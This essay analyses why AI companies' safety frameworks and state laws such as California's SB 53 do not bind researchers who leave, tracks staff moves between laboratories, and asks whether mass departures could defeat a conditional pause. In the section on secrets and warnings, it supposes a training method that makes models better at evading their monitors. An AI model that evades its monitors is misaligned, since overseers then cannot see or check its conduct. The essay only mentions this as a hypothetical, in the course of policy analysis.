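# Safety Commitments That Bind AI Companies but Not Departing Employees

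## What does an AI company's safety commitment bind, and what does a departing employee still owe?

Companies that build the most capable AI models make public promises, called safety commitments, about how they will develop, test, secure and release them. A company sets out these commitments in a document called a safety framework. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and California has required large developers to have one since January 2026. The commitments bind companies, but much of the knowledge of how to build a model is held by their employees, who can resign and do the same work elsewhere. Employment law and contract law offer several ways to restrict people who leave, but employers mostly use them to protect their business, and it is unclear how far any of them could impose a safety duty on a former employee.

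Suppose a researcher who trains large models at a company with a safety framework resigns on a Friday and starts similar work on Monday at a startup without one. On Friday evening she loses access to the model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), unreleased test results and internal risk assessments. Her duty to follow the framework also ends, and her former managers can no longer tell her to run a safety test before a training job or discipline her for skipping one.

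A departing employee still owes the company confidentiality, must return its files and devices, and remains bound by any restrictions she signed that local courts will enforce. Nobody can make her return her sense of which training runs are worth trying, and much of that counts as general skill and knowledge, which she may lawfully take to any job. The company's safety commitment binds the company as much as before, but it doesn't cover anything she does after leaving.

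### Policy, contract and statute

A safety commitment can be a voluntary policy, a term in a contract, or a duty under a statute. Its form determines who has to keep it and who can go to court if it is broken.

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is voluntary. It took effect on July 8, and a company web page updated on December 2 still listed it as the current version (Anthropic, 2026). It commits the company to, among other things, publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer in post and protecting staff from retaliation for reporting breaches. The officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body with the power to elect a majority of the directors) check compliance, along with an outside reviewer whom the company commissions about once a year to look at procedure.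 The policy gives outsiders no right to sue.

Anthropic can also change the policy's text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes were substantial. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, but now separates its own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Other changes were small. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's update log that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, clarified the wording and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid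 rushed tests.

I would be a mistake to read bad faith into this.

Tests that looked sensible in 2023 may be useless now, and a company that could never revise its framework would probably write a vaguer one. Still, a promise that the company can amend is a weak basis for binding someone else. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and found that the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, but noted that these commitments actually govern the most capable systems. This is one analyst's judgment, though it fits how the amendments work.

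A contract is harder to change, because both sides have to agree to alter or drop a term. An AI company might promise a customer, a cloud provider or a government agency that it will test a model before supplying it. Only the signatories are bound by the contract, and normally only they, or an outsider they clearly meant to benefit, can sue over it. Such contracts do touch on safety. Anthropic, for example, has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its policy. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) also describes security terms it imposes on vendors that hold its data. In each case the parties are organisations, and a researcher who works on the deal doesn't become a party to it.

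California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns part of the voluntary practice into a legal duty. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards and how it secures unreleased model weights against both insiders and outsiders. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* counts a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, which excludes former employees, competitors and members of the public.

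SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and similar rules, and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, which means it may go further than the law or differ from it. A breach of the compliance framework therefore exposes Anthropic to a penalty, but a breach of the voluntary policy alone probably does not, unless the company has also made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

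### Why the promise stays with the company

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who work for it. When a corporation makes a promise, its employees don't personally make that promise, even if they drafted the wording. The researcher in the example signed an employment agreement with her company, but she signed nothing with the public and received nothing from it in return.

While she worked there, she still had to follow the framework as she would any other workplace rule, because an employer can tell staff how to do their jobs. Her agreement may well have included a promise to obey company policies, which would make a breach of the framework a breach of contract too. But such a promise ordinarily covers only work for the employer and ends with the job. Even the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the most explicit duties of any employee under Anthropic's policy, has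 them only while in the post, and they pass to a successor when the officer resigns.

The corporate charter works the same way. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the company explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty governs how directors run the corporation and does not bind an engineer who leaves.

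Rost borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that somebody be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification for it and impose consequences. Inside the company, her managers could do all three. From Monday, they can't see her work or ask her to explain it, and they can't penalize her as long as she keeps their secrets and any other terms she signed.

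Frameworks are also hard to apply to a departing employee because most of what they contain is work for an organisation, and better drafting would only partly solve this. One researcher can't publish a company's risk report, appoint its safety officer or commission an outside review of it, least of all at a startup she has just joined. A safety duty that still binds her after she changes employer would have to be one that a single person can carry out, such as refusing to help train a model above some danger threshold without agreed safeguards, or refusing to misreport test results. It would also need a fixed text, because a duty to "follow the framework" would leave open whether she must follow the version in force when she left or each later version that her former employer adopts.

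### What she still owes

The obligations that do outlast a job come from her agreements and from general law. Companies combine them differently, and courts in different places treat them differently, but the basic tools are these:

- A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal confidential information. It usually continues after the job ends, and it often comes with a duty to return documents, code and equipment.
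- A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Trade secret law forbids taking or misusing it, whether or not the employee signed a separate agreement.
- A non-compete bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time.
- Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee still draws pay but does no work and may not join a rival.
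- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even when the critic reveals nothing confidential.
- Equity terms set conditions on shares or similar units. Vested equity is what an employee has already earned. Forfeiture cancels pay or equity that the company has not yet handed over, and clawback takes back what it has already paid or vested.

Whistleblower law cuts across all of these by creating protected disclosures, reports of wrongdoing or danger for which an employer may not retaliate.

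In their usual form, none of these tools includes rules for building AI safely. A non-disclosure agreement may stop the researcher from describing her old company's training method to her new colleagues, but it doesn't require her to test what she builds with them. If the startup releases a dangerous model that she made using only public research and her own skill, she has probably not broken any agreement she signed.

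Anthropic's policy mentions former employees in only one place, where it restricts the company. Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former staff, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. This protects safety-related criticism but doesn't release anyone from confidentiality.

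### Two worries that pull in opposite directions

One worry is that employees who leave an AI company take their skills with them but not its safety commitments. Anthropic makes a related argument that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Staff who leave a careful company for a careless one that has made no safety commitments could add to this problem by helping their new employer build stronger models.

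How much this matters depends on who moves and where they go. The new employer may have its own framework or fall under a statute that requires one, although SB 53 imposes that duty only on companies above a size threshold. People also bring good habits with them. Hiring someone from a careful laboratory may be the quickest way for a startup to learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a rule that prevented such moves would block that too.

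The opposite worry is that what employees know about risk stays inside the company, which is partly by design. Anthropic may redact its public risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, and it shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 the policy called for sharing the full text with all staff who hold regular clearance; they now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says employees who see the unredacted report can object if the public version hides too much. That is a sensible check while they work there. An employee who resigns still knows what was redacted, but can no longer object as an insider and still owes confidentiality. AGORA's text of SB 53 also permits redactions for trade secrets, though the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

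It is hard to protect a company's secrets while letting former employees warn about dangers, because the same fact can be both a secret and a warning. Suppose a departing researcher knows that a particular training method makes models better at evading their monitors. The method may be a valuable secret that her new employer would like to have. Regulators ought to hear about the evasion, but she may not be able to explain it convincingly without describing the method. A broad ban on disclosure would block her warning along with the secret, while a broad freedom to speak could let her share the method with competitors. A workable rule has to distinguish between audiences and purposes, so that she can describe the method to a regulator but not to a rival company.

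### Four tests for any tool

Whether a restriction on departing staff does anything for safety depends on four questions.

1. Does the tool reach conduct at the new employer? The old company's workplace rules do not. A restriction that only delays the researcher's start date affects when she does the work, and leaves open how she does it once she arrives.
2. Is its content safety, or only competition? A ban on joining a rival applies equally to a rival with excellent safeguards and to one with none. A safety term would have to separate them, or regulate the work itself.
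3. Can anyone besides the former employer enforce it, or stop that employer from waiving it? A company might release a former researcher from her obligations in a settlement, or because it wants a favour from her new employer. If the duty exists to protect the public, somebody who represents the public needs a say in that.
4. Does it leave warnings about danger free? The researcher should be able to tell a suitable authority about a serious risk without first asking the company for permission, and without losing money she has already earned.

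The old workplace rule shows why a tool has to pass more than one of these tests. It covered safety and probably left the employee free to raise an alarm, but it fails because it stopped applying when she resigned and only the company could ever enforce it against her.

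## Where do departing researchers go, and do the same commitments apply there?

At least three in five of the researchers and engineers who recently left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, joined another large company with its own safety framework and came under that company's commitments instead. Some startups have also hired people who built leading AI systems and have raised more than a billion dollars, but no American state law yet requires them to write a framework.

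### What the mobility data show

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports Zeki's analysis. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. It counted research scientists, applied scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", and left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job.

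DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but the margin has shrunk. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's figures for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. These aren't quite comparable with DeepMind's latest figure, which covers a single quarter that hadn't ended when Zeki compiled its data.

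You also can't tell from a falling ratio how many people left. A laboratory that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio falls to 2 to 1 if departures rise to 60, or if departures stay at 10 and hiring falls to 20. Nolan doesn't give the number of hires or departures.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The published figures don't break down the other 40%, who could be at Microsoft, at universities, at startups or out of work. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that an unusually large number were starting companies and taking friends along. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic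 than the reverse.

DeepMind may have gained specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, although Zeki concluded that it had a net loss of expertise in these areas. Zeki based this on the share of specialists, which was 19.2% among leavers and 15.6% among joiners. If DeepMind hired two people for every leaver over those 12 months, then for every 100 departures it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31.

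Public information also goes out of date quickly. Nolan's article of August 27 listed Wojciech Czarnecki, a former DeepMind researcher, as chief technology officer of Fundamental. Eleven days later Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that Czarnecki had joined a different startup. Zeki may undercount the people in these jobs, and its exclusion of executives leaves out some of the departures that matter most. The data also don't cover what people do in their new jobs, so an engineer who joins Meta to test models for dangerous abilities counts the same as one who joins to make models more capable.

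### What a mover carries

Two departures in June 2026 drew particular attention. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most language models), announced a move to OpenAI. Within two days, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, announced a move to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained the decision, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

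Both researchers moved from one company with a safety framework to another. They now work under different danger thresholds and different managers, and each company can rewrite its own framework.

Researchers like these bring more to a new employer than files they could copy. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists. Researchers who move also remember which methods worked and which experiments failed. Knowing about the failures can be valuable, because a failed large training run costs a great deal of money and someone who has seen one may be able to help a new team avoid repeating it. Trade secret law restricts some of this knowledge, though not general skill. Recruiting can also turn one departure into several, as the AlphaFold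 moves suggest.

All this probably speeds up the new employer, but the published evidence is mostly indirect. Investors and companies behave as if it does. In 2024, Google licensed the technology of Shazeer's startup, Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. Kahn attributes a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price to the news of the two departures in June. Those figures reflect what people expect a researcher to be worth. Measuring the speed-up itself would require comparing an employer's progress before and after the hire, and separating the newcomer's contribution from that of extra money, chips and colleagues. Companies keep most of the information needed for that private.

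Researchers can take knowledge to a new employer, but the employer may not use it. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations in the industry and treat staff moves as a way of transferring knowledge. Jared Kaplan's work at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more computing power and data, became the basis of Anthropic's strategy after Kaplan helped found the company. Several people who had refined OpenAI's GPT-4o model after its initial training went on to found Thinking Machines Lab. Fletcher and Khan say this could speed up the new company's work, but don't measure whether it did, and three of those founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. They also argue that Elon Musk's xAI never systematically used the experience that its co-founder Igor Babuschkin brought from DeepMind in reinforcement learning,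 which trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success.

Computing power limits what a mover can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance with a simple formula:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training, *f_h* converts that money into computing operations, and *f_a* converts the operations into performance. The last step depends on the quality of the training methods, which a skilled newcomer can improve even though she can't bring her old employer's budget with her.

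Pilz and colleagues cite research which found that between 2012 and 2022, better image recognition methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months. If language models improved at that pace, a researcher whose knowledge was nine months ahead of her new colleagues' would help them roughly as much as doubling their computing power. A startup with one twentieth of a leading company's computing power would perform as if it had one tenth. That is a big gain from one hire or group of hires, but the startup would still be well behind.

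Departing researchers probably matter most at companies that already have plenty of money for chips. These include large rivals and, more recently, some startups.

### When the company keeps its promise and loses its staff

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a startup's technology and hires its key people without buying the startup. Google's deal with Character.AI was of this kind, though Fletcher and Khan call it an acquisition. The difference matters for safety commitments because an acquisition gives the buyer control of the company that made them. After a license-and-hire deal, the startup remains a separate company with the same commitments but far fewer people.

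In July 2023 Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, was one of seven companies that gave the White House voluntary commitments, including security testing of new models before release and protection for unreleased model weights. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also agreed to pay a reported $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models.

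Inflection didn't break its commitments by losing its staff. The promises to test models applied only to systems more powerful than those already on the market. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses and gave up competing to build such systems, which made the promises easy to keep. In May 2024, two months after the deal, it signed a further set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul.

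But Microsoft had signed the White House commitments too, so the people who moved there from Inflection joined a company that had made the same promises. That makes Inflection a poor example of staff escaping a safety commitment. Microsoft's own signature protected the public in this case. If Microsoft had not signed, Inflection's commitments would not have stopped the same team from building the same models there without any commitment.

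Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger, although Microsoft hadn't bought the company, and then cleared it. The review was about competition, not safety, but it shows that the law can treat a team moving with its know-how as the transfer of a business rather than just as separate resignations.

In a recent license-and-hire deal, DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported the terms, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal. The staff moved from a small company to one with a published framework and heavier legal duties, which is probably the usual direction, since the buyers are large. Such deals can leave a company's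 commitment covering few or no staff, but they will often put the people who move under more rules than before.

### Billion-dollar startups and the laws that miss them

Other researchers leave to found companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year employee, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. It had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean also wrote that productivity per person was at least ten times what the team's members had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that the announcement doesn't name. A founder addressing investors and recruits has good reason to sound optimistic, and custom tools could account for much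 of the gain.

The funding announcement describes Discovery Loop as a public benefit corporation and contains no safety commitment. The omission is weak evidence about the company's plans, because few people would look for a safety policy there. However, public benefit status doesn't by itself require anyone to test a model.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, left to launch Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and in September Kahn reported that it had added six "cofounders", four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Its stated aim is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Kahn counts it among the "neolabs", young companies such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, many of them founded by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

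Whether a law covers such a company depends mostly on how much computing it uses to train models and how much revenue it has. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that they too must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses.

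New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now uses the same thresholds as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced a computing-power definition of large developers with California's revenue test. Davis Polk adds that the law applies to developers who develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Under both laws, the count of computing operations includes a developer's later training of an earlier model. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits from 2028.

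Brookings, a think tank, estimates that only five to eight companies meet both tests and count as large developers under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, and Brookings also writes that no existing model reaches the computing threshold, in which case the law would cover no one.

A well-funded startup can reach the computing threshold. If it rents chips similar to Nvidia's H100 at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. Prices vary, and this leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, but a company that has raised over a billion dollars could afford it. Such a company falls outside the framework requirement because its revenue is too low.

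A company can train an extremely capable model without meeting the revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, for example, says it will build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything. A company with that plan would have no revenue while it trained the model, and would owe no transparency report on it until release. The test also works with a delay, so a startup that began selling in January 2027 and passed $500 million in revenue by spring would not become a large developer until January 2028.

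Rich investors don't necessarily change this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop and has revenue far above the threshold. But under the text of the act in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), two companies are affiliates only if one controls the other or a third party controls both. One investment among many in a funding round presumably doesn't amount to control.

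A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, because the model's ability to help someone attack a computer network doesn't depend on sales. There is still a reasonable case for sparing small companies. Compliance costs would burden a 43-person company more than they burden Google, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a light-touch law aimed at the most powerful and expensive models.

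The European Union's AI Act has no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is one tenth of the American threshold, or about $14 million of computing on the same assumptions. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough threshold for those duties. The rules apply only to models a company places on the EU market, so a startup that is still doing research may fall outside them.

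This table sets out how the rules apply to the places a departing researcher might go.

| Destination | Published safety framework? | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta | Yes, by law | All duties | All duties | Audits from 2028 | Yes, for models on the EU market |
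| Startup above 10^26 operations, with revenue of $500 million or less | Only if it chooses | Transparency reports and other lighter duties | Transparency reports and other lighter duties | No audit duty for large developers | Yes, for models on the EU market, whatever its revenue |
| Startup below 10^26 operations | Only if it chooses | No | No | No audit duty for large developers | Systemic-risk duties above 10^25; lighter duties or none below |
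| Company that only builds products on other developers' models | Only if it chooses | No | No | No audit duty for large developers | Usually not as a model provider |

The last row includes many ordinary technology jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the New York law. A researcher who joins one may still work on safety, but her new employer has no duty to publish a framework.

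Investors could ask for safety commitments that the law doesn't require. The British government has invested in Ineffable through its Sovereign AI programme, and a public investor can write safety terms into an investment agreement.

### When leaving spreads safety practice

Fletcher and Khan date Anthropic's founding to between December 2020 and February 2021, when senior staff left OpenAI together because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They included Dario Amodei, who ran research; Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy; and Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author. A strict contract barring them from working on AI elsewhere might have protected OpenAI's business but also prevented a good deal of safety research.

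The practice of publishing frameworks spread too. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking companies for safety policies at the same time, so this order doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic. But an example from a direct competitor probably made it harder to argue that a framework was impractical.

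The same departures also strengthened competition. Fletcher and Khan argue that Anthropic's success accelerated the race its founders had partly hoped to moderate. The departing group brought Anthropic both Chris Olah's research on understanding the inner workings of models and Kaplan's expertise in making models more powerful.

People still leave over safety and ethics. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future, more capable AI, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He said publicly that safety had not kept pace with product work. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind's safety team in June 2026 over a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks, after arguing against it internally for months. In cases like these, the employee holds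 a stricter standard than the employer, and leaving may be the only way to keep to it.

Fletcher and Khan see a wider pattern in which safety-minded staff leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or come back. They warn that this concentrates safety expertise outside the largest laboratory. It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this pattern, because their map covers prominent leaders and not ordinary researchers, and it isn't obvious how to sort people into the two groups. The concern is still sensible, because researchers who leave can publish safety work that their former employer may read, but they can no longer object in a meeting when managers want to skip a test.

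A departing researcher's influence over safety commitments also depends on their role at the next company. Anthropic's founders could adopt a framework because they ran the company, and even they took more than two and a half years to publish one. Dean and Silver now have the same freedom, and enough money to train a very large model in much less time. An engineer who joins either company can argue for a framework but can't adopt one.

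## Can the threat of staff leaving stop a company from pausing?

A company will probably carry on with its plans if one engineer objects or resigns, but several hundred who threaten to resign together can overturn a board decision, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. If a well-equipped rival were willing to hire them, a similar threat could probably defeat a conditional pause, which is a promise to stop training or release if a stated danger sign appears. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a pause for this reason.

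### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and a majority of its directors could legally act without warning or a formal meeting. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees and investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, got little notice.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Another count has 745 signatures. The letter was inconsistent about how firm the threat was. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*, written when about 500 people had signed, quotes the signatories as saying both that they "may choose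 to resign" and that they would leave "imminently" unless the whole board went.

Microsoft made the threat believable when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to anyone else who wanted to leave. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that by the morning after the firing, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to receive them and to take over the equity of employees who followed. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion. In 2026, Nadella testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

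Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that Altman's dismissal had put the deal in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was back on track as soon as he returned, and put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. Split evenly among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though other investors could sell too and long-serving staff presumably held much more than recent hires.

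Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Helen Toner, who lost hers, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said the offer had also changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. If the employees had carried out their threats, the board would have had 23 left, too few to do much for that mission.

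A large enough group of employees can defeat a board that has the legal right to act, if they have somewhere to go. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff nearly everything they would otherwise have lost by leaving: the same colleagues, the same leaders, plenty of computing power and compensation for their shares. Few employers could match that, and an employee who leaves alone would rarely get it.

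It is harder to say what the episode implies for a pause, because the directors weren't trying to impose one. Toner told the court that they acted on a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Some people who signed the letter weren't defending faster development either. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Another signer, a former employee named Campbell, told the jury she feared that her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. (That testimony comes from a trial report on the website SarkariForms, which appears to be a repost.)

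A pause might provoke less anger than Altman's dismissal did. OpenAI's directors barely explained their decision, and Nadella complained of not getting a straight answer from them. A company that pauses because a model has crossed a published danger threshold can point to a rule its staff knew about when they joined. But a pause would idle the people who train the largest models, while Altman's dismissal didn't take away anyone else's work. Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who threatened to move to Microsoft would have done so, because the board gave way first.

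### The case that staff incentives work against a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the lesson to pauses soon afterwards. It concerns companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its author begins by admitting to knowing almost nothing about how these companies govern themselves and to assuming that they have no real plan for a pause.

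The argument is that a sudden pause would leave some employees with little to do and force others into new roles. It would most affect those who make frontier models more capable, who tend to have high status and long-standing connections that they could use to rally their colleagues. They also know things that would help a competitor. A company that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause, and if it pauses anyway, it will lose people to companies that don't.

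The post also describes a risk to everyone else. Researchers who leave a paused company for less advanced ones may bring those companies closer to the same danger. Each additional company that gets there might miss the warning sign or ignore it.

Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary personnel management:

- Warn staff early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause, and announce when one looks likely within a year.
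- Keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other work.
- Offer paid time off to those who are unhappy, for several years if necessary.
- Build a culture in which people expect to make some sacrifices for safety.
- Agree on pause commitments with other companies.

Perhaps the most useful remedy, suggested by one commenter, is to pay employees mainly in money that keeps its value if the company stops building stronger models. Shares would lose value in a long pause because the company's expected future profits would fall. Another commenter thought companies should buy back shares that employees already hold. The OpenAI share sale shows why this matters, since staff there could see how much money they might lose in the crisis.

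Commenters disagreed about how hard it would be to find other work for everyone. One proposed moving the whole company to safety research so that the pause could end sooner. The post's author doubted that a large company could switch within days, but liked the idea of giving each employee a "pause role" in advance. Another commenter said that software companies reorganise all the time, and that the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. That seems right for support staff, but a researcher who has spent years making models stronger may not be happy or very useful on a safety project picked in a hurry.

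The most sceptical commenter thought that pausing would fail even with contented staff, because a company that pays its researchers not to advance the technology uses up its savings while losing its lead. The commenter added that this keeps scarce researchers off the market only until newcomers learn the same skills, and that AI that can do AI research would eventually make those researchers less necessary. Later evidence supports this last point. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI does most of the work, losing 50 researchers may hurt a company less than it would have in 2023. However, those 50 could also get much more done at a new company if it has good models and enough chips.

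Other commenters expected governments to intervene before staff departures became a problem, perhaps by nationalising the laboratories and forbidding researchers to work for anyone else, or by imposing a pause. Either step would make the threat of staff leaving much weaker.

### How many people would have to leave?

A pause slows the field only if the work it stops exceeds the work that leavers add elsewhere. Suppose that a company pauses frontier training for *T* months, that *N* researchers would otherwise have done that work, and that *L* of them leave at once for companies that haven't paused. Let *m* be how much each leaver adds at the new company, compared with what she added at the old one. Then:

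$$\text{work removed from the field} = T\,(N - L\,m)$$

The value of *m* could be below 1 if the new employer is short of chips or the departing employee needs months to settle in, or above 1 if she knows something that makes her new colleagues faster. The table's numbers are invented. It assumes 400 researchers and a six-month pause, which stops 2,400 researcher-months of work.

| Researchers who leave | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 |
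|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (25%) | 2,100 removed | 1,800 removed | 1,500 removed |
| 200 (50%) | 1,800 removed | 1,200 removed | 600 removed |
| 388 (97%, the share who signed at OpenAI) | 1,236 removed | 72 removed | 1,092 added |

If people who leave a paused company are only as productive in their new jobs as they were before, the pause still slows the field unless the whole staff leaves. Departures can make the field move faster than it would have without a pause only if the people who leave achieve more at the new company than they did at the old one. That can happen when someone brings a valuable method, but few new employers have enough computing power to benefit that much and don't already know the method.

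The delay may not last, though, because people who leave during a pause usually don't come back when it ends. In the case where 100 leave and *m* is 1.5, the pause removes 1,500 researcher-months. Afterwards the company has 300 researchers at work and the leavers do the work of 150, so the field does 450 researcher-months of work each month, up from 400. The extra 50 a month make up the delay in 30 months if the company doesn't replace the people it lost.

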